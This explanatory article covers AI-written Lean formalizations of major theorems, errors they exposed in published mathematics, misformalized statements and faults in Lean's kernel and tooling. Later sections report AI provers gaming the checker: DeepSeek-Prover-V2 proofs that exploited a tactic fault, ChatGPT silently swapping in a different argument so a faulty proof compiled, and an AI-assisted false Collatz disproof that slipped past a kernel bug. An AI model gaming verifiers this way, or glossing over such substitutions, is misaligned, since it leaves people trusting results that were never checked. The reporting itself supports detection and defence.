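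Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* collects research papers that AI has formalized and shows the original statements beside the Lean versions. A notice on the site says that the kernel has checked the formalizations and that they contain no `sorry`. It adds that people still need to verify that the formal statements are faithful and that the major theorems the papers cite are stated correctly. If a formal proof assumes a slightly too strong version of a cited theorem, the kernel will accept everything that follows from it.

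Tan objects to AI-written formalizations for a different reason. He argues that most such projects aim only to show that a particular theorem is true, and leave behind disorganised code and unusual definitions that nobody else can build on. He acknowledges some exceptions, but he is not a neutral judge, because he wrote his own formalization without AI and presents it as a better model. If he is right about the typical project, its theorems may be correct but of little use to other authors. Those authors would have to prove the results again in Mathlib's terms, or cite them informally and lose the kernel's check on whether they had used them correctly.

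## What has machine checking found in the published literature, and at what cost?

A formal proof can expose faults in the paper it follows, even if nobody builds on the formal proof, because whoever formalizes the paper has to prove every step or find a way round the steps that fail. For decades formalization was too slow to use on more than a few famous theorems. In 2026 AI systems made it fast enough for a whole branch of the literature, the classification of finite simple groups.

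### The longest proof in mathematics

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row always gives a member of the collection, and every member can be undone by another or by itself. Examples are the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same and the 120 ways of rearranging five cards.

Many groups break into smaller ones. A group N inside a group G is a normal subgroup if undoing any member of G, applying a member of N and then redoing the member of G always gives a member of N. G then breaks into N and a second group, which is what remains of G when we ignore differences that come from N. Breaking up the cube's rotations as far as possible gives four groups, with 2, 2, 3 and 2 members (2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24). A group that does not break up is called simple. Its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only the identity, the transformation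 that changes nothing.

The classification lists every finite simple group. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), these are the cyclic groups with a prime number of members, the alternating groups (half of all the rearrangements of five or more objects), sixteen infinite families built from finite number systems, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ members. Much of the difficulty is in proving that there are no other finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

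Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. But the case of quasithin groups remained a gap for more than two decades (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FORMATHEORIA*). Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. That year Aschbacher wrote that, to his knowledge, this closed the last gap, according to the online magazine Plus. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later had to fill in another omitted case.

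Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups on 26 October 2026. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors and reports 2.05 million declarations, which are definitions, theorems and other named items. Lean's kernel has checked every step, but it cannot check whether the formal statement correctly expresses the classification theorem.

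### Thirty-four deviations

The agents found many problems in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom describes another 34 as noteworthy deviations from the published record, which it had to resolve before it could complete the proof. Samoilova (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that some of the published statements had counterexamples and that some repairs needed new mathematical arguments. Group theorists who knew the original proof took part in the work.

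Even if each of the 34 problems were in a different article, they would affect fewer than 7% of the articles. Lamport found errors in a third of the papers that Bergman reviewed, but the two figures measure different things. Lamport counted any false statement in a proof, whereas Axiom's 34 exclude minor problems. The agents also needed only the parts of each article that lead to the classification, so they could have missed errors elsewhere. And group theorists had been reading and repairing this literature for decades, which is more attention than most papers get.

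### A false step behind a true theorem

The most substantial of the 34 deviations concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result used to show that the list is complete.

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved the odd order theorem, which implies that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of members. Such a group must contain an involution, a transformation that undoes itself, such as swapping two cards. Richard Brauer had proposed in 1954 to identify simple groups through the centralizers of their involutions. The centralizer C(t) of an involution t consists of the members of the group that commute with t, meaning that applying them before or after t gives the same result.

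In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) calls a group G unbalanced if it has an involution t for which O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G). Here C(t) is the centralizer of t, and O(X) is the largest odd-order normal subgroup of X.

The rotations of a cube form a balanced group. Each half-turn commutes with either 8 or 4 of the 24 rotations, depending on its axis, so its centralizer has 8 or 4 members. The size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, so the centralizer's only subgroup of odd size is the identity by itself, which O(G) always contains.

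The group G of rearrangements of five cards is unbalanced. Let t swap cards 1 and 2. It commutes with 12 rearrangements, because cards 1 and 2 can stay or swap, and cards 3, 4 and 5 can go in any of six orders. Three of the 12 leave cards 1 and 2 in place and either cycle the other three cards or leave them in place too. These three form O(C(t)). But the normal subgroups of G have 1, 60 and 120 members, so O(G) contains only the identity.

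An odd part like this complicates Brauer's plan, because it appears in the centralizer without coming from an odd normal subgroup of the whole group. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups in which this happens. If the theorem had left one out, the classification of finite simple groups might have left out a simple group.

The theorem's 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, so adding detail could not have fixed the proof. The theorem is still true, and Cureton and colleagues proved it another way, which they explain in a paper released with the code. Axiom says the project also produced a new result in group theory that the formal proof uses.

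The original proof of the classification, as printed, was still incomplete after 2004, and every paper that relied on it inherited the gap. Mathematicians could not have found the gap by using the classification, because both the classification and the Unbalanced Group Theorem are true. Someone had to go back through the 1986 argument, which people who only cite the classification have no reason to do.

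### Papers that do not fit together

Nie and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, formalized part of the same literature with an AI-assisted workflow called FormaTheoria. In about seven months they produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean, covering the odd order theorem and several later results but not the whole classification. They describe misprints, missing conditions, ambiguous wording, incomplete arguments and incorrect statements in mathematical sources.

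They also had to deal with papers that are each correct but use incompatible definitions. Two authors may define the same object by different conventions, or use one name for different objects, and a later author can combine their theorems without noticing. Such a proof fails in Lean, because a theorem about one object does not automatically apply to the other. Someone then has to prove or disprove that the two definitions agree.

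When a proof fails, it may be hard to tell whether the source is wrong, the AI mistranslated it, or the argument depends on a result that nobody has formalized yet. FormaTheoria therefore keeps the context of each source statement and has people handle problems that need mathematical judgement.

The developers of a separate Lean project on the odd order theorem set out to formalize three textbooks in full. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the last `sorry` in the code stood for one case of the Brauer–Suzuki theorem, a result about groups with an even number of members. The textbooks cite this case without proving it, so the developers had to build a large body of theory from another book. They had removed this `sorry` by 7 August 2026, but they may not have covered all three textbooks, because a theorem that nobody has stated in the code leaves no `sorry`.

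### A lemma from 1965 and a theorem from 2006

Formalization has exposed faults outside group theory too. Crystalline cohomology is a cohomology theory for shapes defined over finite number systems. It depends on divided powers, which stand in for expressions such as xⁿ/n! where dividing by n! is impossible. Norbert Roby worked out many of their basic properties in the 1960s. In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found a faulty lemma in Roby's 1965 paper while formalizing this material for Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem.

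Crystalline cohomology relied on Roby's work, so the error left part of its foundations without a valid proof. Specialists found a different argument that proves what the theory needs. *New Scientist* reported the episode under the headline "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof" (Wheeler 2024).

Formalization exposed a false theorem in physics. The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass, and the two-Higgs-doublet model is a popular theory with two such fields instead of one. Its potential V gives the energy for each pair of field values and is stable if that energy never falls below some fixed number. A widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a condition that was supposed to be necessary and sufficient for stability. Tooby-Smith showed in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into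 Lean* (March 2026) that the condition is not sufficient.

V depends on four real numbers K₀, K₁, K₂ and K₃, where K₀ is at least √(K₁² + K₂² + K₃²). The 2006 condition considers one direction at a time, which means fixing the ratios of the other three numbers to K₀ and letting K₀ grow. A simple potential shows why this is not enough:

V = (K₀ − K₁)² − K₂.

The potential V is unstable because it has no lower bound, even though it is bounded below in every fixed direction. In any direction where K₁ is less than K₀, the squared term eventually outgrows K₂. If K₁ equals K₀, then K₂ and V must both be 0. But when K₁ = N², K₂ = N, K₃ = 0 and K₀ = √(N⁴ + N²), K₀ − K₁ is less than ½, so V is less than ¼ − N, which falls without limit as N grows. The direction changes slightly with N, so checking fixed directions never reveals the problem.

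Tooby-Smith verified in Lean that an explicit unstable potential satisfies the 2006 condition, and proved a correct condition in which a single constant has to work for all directions. He expects little effect on later work, because many authors consider only the fourth-degree terms of V, and the error does not affect the 2006 paper's conclusions about those. He chose the paper because it was a standard reference that seemed easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong.

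### Faults that AI reviewers missed

AI systems can also look for errors by reading a paper as a referee would, which takes much less work than formalizing it. In *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (2026), Enomoto describes a project that used both methods. Enomoto, who left academia in 2024, wrote the paper with several AI systems, which contributed to most of the proofs.

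The paper concerns collections of algebraic objects called modules. Some collections are closed under taking quotients and others under taking submodules, and the conjecture is that there are equally many of both kinds at every size. The paper proves this for all sizes up to four, among other cases. Enomoto had GPT-5.6-Sol and two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, review the manuscript many times. On 31 July 2026 Enomoto asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize the manuscript in Lean, and the next day this work exposed gaps in the proofs for sizes three and four that several independent AI reviews had not found.

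GPT-5.6-Sol repaired the gaps and completed a first formal version on 7 August, after eight days of continuous work. Two days later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that were not in the paper. Removing them took until 10 August. The paper is dated 21 August, so formalization had removed the gaps before other mathematicians could rely on the proofs.

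The AI agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem for Anthropic also reviewed one another's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes an excerpt from the project's last evening, in which a Claude agent rechecks a lemma that it had approved and another agent had questioned. The agent that approved the lemma had assumed that two maps must be equal if they agree after multiplication by r. But on a clock face, doubling 3 o'clock and doubling 9 o'clock both give 6 o'clock. The maps in the lemma could differ in a similar way, so the lemma was false as written.

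In this case, an AI reviewer found the mistake. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time trying to write one. Anthropic reports that such reviews caught several false statements early. AI review helps decide what is worth trying to prove, but Enomoto's experience shows that agreement among reviewers does not establish that a proof is correct.

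### How serious are the faults?

The table puts the most serious faults first. It includes the missing case that Tao found in his own paper.

| Work | Published | Fault found | What was wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the two-Higgs-doublet model | 2006 | 2026 | The theorem is false | Little effect expected on later work |
| Unbalanced Group Theorem | 1986 | 2026 | The proof uses a false assertion | True by a new proof, and the classification stands |
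| Roby's lemma on divided powers | 1965 | 2024 | The lemma is faulty | Crystalline cohomology stands by another argument |
| Tao's inequality | 2023 | 2023 | One estimate fails for n = 3 | True after a small repair |
| Enomoto's cases of sizes three and four | 2026 | 2026, before release | The proofs have gaps | True after repair |
| Misprints, table errors and missing assumptions in the classification | Various | 2026 | Mostly minor slips | Corrected in the formal proof |

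Axiom's other 33 noteworthy deviations are too varied to fit in one row, but the classification holds despite them. Only the physics paper's main result was false. This matches Bergman's reviews, where most of the faulty papers still had correct results.

The choice of what to formalize could distort this picture. People usually pick important theorems that many mathematicians have used, and if one were false, it would probably have caused trouble already. False theorems may be more common in papers that few people use. Successful formalizations also overrepresent true theorems, since nobody can formally prove a false one. If a team gives up, outsiders may not know whether the theorem was false or just too hard to formalize.

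Reports of errors attract more attention than audits that find none. One such audit is Asher (2026), *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, which used AI agents to compare selected parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers it was based on. None of the differences was a mathematical error in the papers or the Lean code. But this was a limited test of the papers, because Anthropic's agents often proved only the special cases they needed.

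Tooby-Smith draws a worrying conclusion from finding an error in one of the first physics papers that anyone tried to formalize, but a single error is weak evidence about how common such errors are. If it was the only one in the first five papers, for example, the finding would barely rule out an error rate of 1%, which would produce at least one error among five papers about 5% of the time. The error does suggest that a paper can be a standard reference for twenty years without anyone checking its main theorem carefully enough.

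Judging by these audits, the unaudited literature probably contains many faulty proofs of true theorems, including some that whole fields depend on. The audits give no reliable estimate of how many theorems are false.

### From six years to eleven days

Formalizing the odd order theorem took six years, which shows how much work this kind of audit used to take. Georges Gonthier and 14 co-authors completed the formalization in Rocq in 2012 and described it the following year, according to *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026). The table compares it with later projects, using figures from Nie and colleagues, Anthropic and Axiom. The last column is the number of lines divided by the time taken.

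| Project | Completed | Lines of code | Time | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem, with supporting libraries | 2012 | about 150,000 | 6 years | about 70 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2022 | about 90,000 | 18 months | about 160 |
| FormaTheoria | 2026 | 994,000 | 7 months | about 4,700 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 13 million | 11 days | about 1.2 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | 43.1 million | 24 days | about 1.8 million |

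Lines of code are a poor measure of mathematical content, especially when AI systems write repetitive code, but the change in speed is far too large for this to explain. People had expected it to take years to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's project at Imperial College London is funded from 2024 to 2029, and its goal for that period is only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

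In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete proof that a team of Claude agents had produced between 7 and 17 August. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional advice on priorities, but wrote none of the other mathematics or Lean code. The agents proved 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, building on Mathlib and some files from Buzzard's project and one other project. They generated about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces.

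The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University that maps which theorems depend on which others. An agent could pick an unproved statement from this map and work on it while other agents worked on the rest.

Checking the finished proof from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard found the proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it has only about five times as many lines.

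Updating the proof also takes a lot of work. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files, or 19%, needed individual repair. The code is also very repetitive, because each agent worked on its own theorem separately. By Claude's own assessment, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

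Smaller projects no longer need a large company's resources. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents on two new research papers. The agents formalized all seven target theorems without human help, while a commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

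### Can checking keep up with AI-written mathematics?

Axiom's agents worked through about 15,000 pages in 24 days, or 625 pages a day. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. If they averaged 25 pages each, Axiom could formalize all of them in about a month at that speed. This suggests that checking could keep up with even very large releases, if somebody pays for the computing.

New papers may be harder to check than this estimate implies, because they can draw on any part of mathematics. Auguste Poiroux of the company Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*). AI systems are now filling some of these gaps. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, turning about 7,500 pages of algebraic geometry into some 16 million lines of code. Authors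 can import its theorems into their own formal proofs.

Checking was still behind in autumn 2026. About 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts came without any Lean code. Xena warned on 12 November that the code for the others needed some tests before anyone relied on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically.

Once formal proofs are easy to produce, the main limit is the number of people who understand the mathematics well enough to judge what an AI system has written. In a small trial without a review step, FormaTheoria's agents translated only six of ten statements correctly. AI reviewers can catch many of the mistakes, but a person still has to decide whether to trust the result.

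Mathlib's backlog of proposed changes grew from about 1,500 in 2025 to more than 2,600 by mid-2026. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, which nobody could do for 13 million lines. Much of the Fermat proof is also too specialised to help other authors, since it proves several famous theorems only in restricted forms. Claude suggested using the files as a reference for writing more general versions for Mathlib, but this would also take experts' time.

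Students can gain that expertise by formalizing proofs by hand, but AI systems are taking over some of the work. Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska had started a project to formalize her theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. In early 2026 an AI system from Math, Inc. finished the 8-dimensional formalization before they did, then translated the 24-dimensional paper into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Hariharan's team had been saving part of the project for an undergraduate's thesis.

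## What can still be wrong after a proof has been checked?

Kevin Buzzard warned on his blog, Xena, that OpenAI's Lean code still needed tests. He proposed four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean's official kernel. He saw no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail any of these tests.

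### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

Buzzard illustrates the question about statements with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The version below differs only in the order of a few symbols.

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Suppose an author states in Lean that if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers (written ℕ) include 0. For example, 0³ + 0³ = 0³ and 5³ + 0³ = 5³. To correct the statement, the author has to assume that a and b are positive.

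A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, which does little damage because the kernel will reject every supposed proof of it. Suppose the author had fixed the problem with 0 but also assumed that n is a multiple of 4. Every such aⁿ is a fourth power, so the statement follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat proved. Lean would accept his short argument as a proof of a theorem named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

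### Code that covers less than the paper

Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 (13%) whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, and Buzzard suspects that the company released the papers before some of the formalizations were finished.

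A more recent release has the same limitation. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the topology of an ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The papers state that there are infinitely many such spheres, but the Lean proof covers only one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

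A Lean expert can usually spot a mismatch of this kind by reading the main statement, but this is much harder when the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib in one proposed Lean version. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines from the AI-written library Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of these contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

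Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If someone had mistyped the definition of the Monster, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and nobody could have proved it. But a definition that accidentally let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof would not reveal that mistake.

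### Audits of formal statements

AI developers use benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove, to measure how well their systems prove theorems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks of about 10,300 statements in five popular Lean benchmarks and their variants. Most were warnings about possible problems, including 1,518 places where a statement might divide by zero, which Lean permits and evaluates as 0. Many such warnings are harmless, and on one benchmark an AI filter dismissed about a third of them.

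A computer could certify that something was wrong for 398 of the findings. These include statements with a counterexample, statements whose assumptions nothing can satisfy, and problems stated as axioms, which a system can "solve" by citing the axiom. The ProverBench benchmark had 199 such axioms. The audit gives no overall error rate because several of the variants share problems, which the totals count more than once.

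One benchmark problem concerned a repeating sequence with smallest period N, meaning that N is the fewest places one can shift the sequence without changing it. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it. The assumption could therefore never hold, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

Faults like these can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were certifiably wrong and gave both versions to two AI systems. Neither system proved any of the originals, but one proved three of the corrected statements and the other proved two. Conversely, restoring the full strength of statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

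Google DeepMind's repository of research problems in Lean has stricter quality control, because people with expertise in both Lean and the subject review every contribution. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the repository had 7,559 statements and that contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that don't faithfully express the intended mathematics. The table shows the six types of misformalization.

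| Type | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of the text | 140 | A problem asks for a graph, but the Lean version fixed the graph's points in advance |
| Misunderstanding of Lean's objects | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the endless zeros above a polynomial's highest term, and 0 is even |
| Unstated convention in the source | 23 | The source meant only sufficiently large numbers |
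| Error in repeating the problem | 15 | One paper omits the "at most" that an earlier paper had included |
| Misreading of Lean's notation | 9 | A misplaced bracket asked whether single ratios were infinite, instead of whether the ratios grew without limit |
| Error in the original mathematics | 1 | The published problem was itself wrong |

The first, second and fifth rows are translation errors, which make up 87% of the total. The table includes only errors that people found and fixed. In a later audit of 100 statements from the repository, 14 were unfaithful, and there may be more. Of the 14, seven were still reasonable problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

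AI provers have become one of the best tools for finding such errors. Google DeepMind regularly has AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the statements in the repository. When it succeeds, it is usually because the statement contains a mistake. This works well for open problems, where an easy proof is suspicious, but is less useful for theorems that everyone expects to be provable.

### The Connes dispute

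On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal AI model had disproved Connes' rigidity conjecture. The conjecture concerns the group von Neumann algebra, a structure that mathematicians can construct from any group. Different groups sometimes have the same algebra, but around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if the groups have two properties, known as ICC and property (T). A group is ICC if, for every member g except the identity, there are infinitely many different members of the form hgh⁻¹, where h is in the group. If g commutes with every member, then hgh⁻¹ is always g, so the identity is the only member of an ICC group that commutes with every member.

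OpenAI's counterexample was a pair of different groups with the same algebra, accompanied by about 37,000 lines of Lean code. The next day J. L. Nielsen, of the University of Kansas, published a paper arguing that one of the groups was not ICC and did not have property (T). Mengchen (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that Nielsen traced the proof through the code and concluded that the lemmas about ICC concerned a transformed version of the group, rather than the original with its commuting members. He suggested that the code might define property (T) differently from mathematicians, that the proof might cover only part of the group, or that the group in the code might differ from the one in OpenAI's written description. He acknowledged that he had not used the code to check whether the other group was ICC.

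Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean. In his abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon in September, he reports that this code compiles without `sorry` and concludes that the conjecture remains open. Lean had thus accepted one formal proof that supposedly disproved the conjecture and another that supposedly showed the disproof was invalid. Unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, the two files had to be about different objects. The dispute was about which file matched the mathematics.

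*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026), a paper from later in August, contradicts Nielsen by giving a counterexample to Connes' conjecture. It describes OpenAI's construction as an infinite family of different groups that all have both properties and share the same algebra. If the paper is right, the conjecture is false, and Nielsen's Lean code proves something about a different group from the one in OpenAI's theorem. Specialists have to settle such a dispute by comparing the definitions in the code with the mathematics, because both sides' code can compile.

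### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

Even if the formal statement is faithful, the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. But at x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned code that compiled, because it had silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

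An AI system formalizing a written proof usually revises its Lean version until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel tests only whether that version proves the formal statement. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one. Axiom's agents did this for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, but Axiom reported the false step. Without such a report, a reader may assume that Lean has confirmed the original argument.

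Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow, driven by a suitable outside force, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper is about a periodic function F of two variables, with average 0, and the function G whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. According to the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of G. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

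The paper's argument uses the fact that F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers other than (0, 0). If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), where |k| is the length of k. Passing from F to G can multiply this size by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives adds m more such factors, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. The number of pairs with length near r is roughly proportional to r, so together they contribute about r × r^−3 = r^−2, and these contributions have a finite total. The Lean proof uses a cruder sum with a fourth power, which requires one more derivative of F.

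This calculation supports the paper's version, so the mismatch is not evidence of a mistake. The other main example is an estimate of the effect of pressure, which OpenAI uses to show that two solutions are the same. The paper relies on a published theorem here, while the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has not verified OpenAI's written proof, so it needs the same refereeing as any other paper. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

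They also accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct. The theorem's formal statement came from the *Formal Conjectures* repository with only technical changes, so OpenAI did not write it to suit its proof. The statement covers two of the four outcomes that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts as a solution to its prize problem.

The paper's main theorem has been checked, but anyone who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a written argument that no kernel has examined. If that lemma were wrong, the error could spread even though the paper came with a complete Lean proof. Authors can avoid this risk by importing the lemma from the Lean code and accepting the extra derivative.

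Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because the meaning of an ambiguous sentence can depend on an arbitrarily difficult calculation. Therefore, no program can translate every possible text correctly. The proof does not show that such sentences are common in ordinary papers, and a translator who meets one can ask the author.

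### Does the code compile and prove what it states?

Anyone with a large enough computer can check whether code compiles, but people sometimes skip this step. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a bigger machine.

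Code that once compiled may also stop working. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, on a website written by an AI model, reports what the model found when it used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind the site's claims. Two files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean. Eight theorems in other files now depended on an extra axiom, because the new version proved a basic fact about equality differently. Thirteen claims on the site went beyond what the Lean files proved. After repairs, six different kernels accepted all 26 files, but no kernel could have found the thirteen exaggerated claims.

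Code can also compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. If a file redefined powers so that aⁿ always meant 1, Fermat's Last Theorem would look the same on the page, but it would mean that 1 + 1 is not 1, which is trivial to prove. Rewarding a system for every accepted proof encourages such tricks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a fault in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel. At least three supposed proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault.

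Lean's developers offer a program called Comparator to prevent the author of a proof from changing what the theorem's statement means. According to its description on Reservoir, the user supplies the statement in one file and the proof in another, along with a list of permitted axioms. The person who wants the theorem can therefore write the statement.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated another fault outside the kernel, with a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed Lean's usual checks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault was in a function for extracting part of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Using both results, one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can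 be proved from a contradiction.

The trick needs `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts the result of a compiled program instead of having the kernel check the calculation. Using the tactic adds an axiom, which `#print axioms` lists, so a careful reader would have noticed it. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part of the fault about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

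### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A fault in the kernel itself is more serious, because the axiom list may look normal. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with the help of AI, that contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, although it was not a valid proof.

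*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the fault, which affected definitions that list the ways to build an object. For example, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. Because the smaller trees are inside a list, the kernel converts the definition into a simpler form before checking it. If the definition had an extra ingredient that none of the building rules mentioned, the conversion dropped it, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a contradiction. An earlier stage of Lean would normally have caught the expression, but programs can also send definitions directly to the kernel.

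Kumar's code had also passed nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version in use was outdated and had a different fault. When an expression picked out one part of a larger object, nanoda did not check that it named the right type of object. The skipped expression was of this kind, so nanoda wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed the fault the week before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

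On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and had released corrected versions by 1 August. An AI system from OpenAI then found several more mistakes in the kernel, which the developers also fixed.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, which leaves more room for undetected faults. A second checker is supposed to compensate, but he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda rejected all the additional faults that OpenAI's system had found. That is good evidence that a second checker helps, although people had gone looking for these faults. Paulson also pointed out that Isabelle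 has had faults of its own.

### Checking the checkers

A mathematical proof that a kernel is correct would be better than searching for faults. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project is working towards one by describing Lean's logic inside Lean and trying to prove that a kernel follows it. In July 2026 the proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz case. Completing it would have exposed the fault, which lean4lean's own kernel shared because it copied that part from the official kernel.

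By October another project had got further. De Moura (2026) announced con-leche, a new kernel that comes with a proof of its consistency, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for everyday use.

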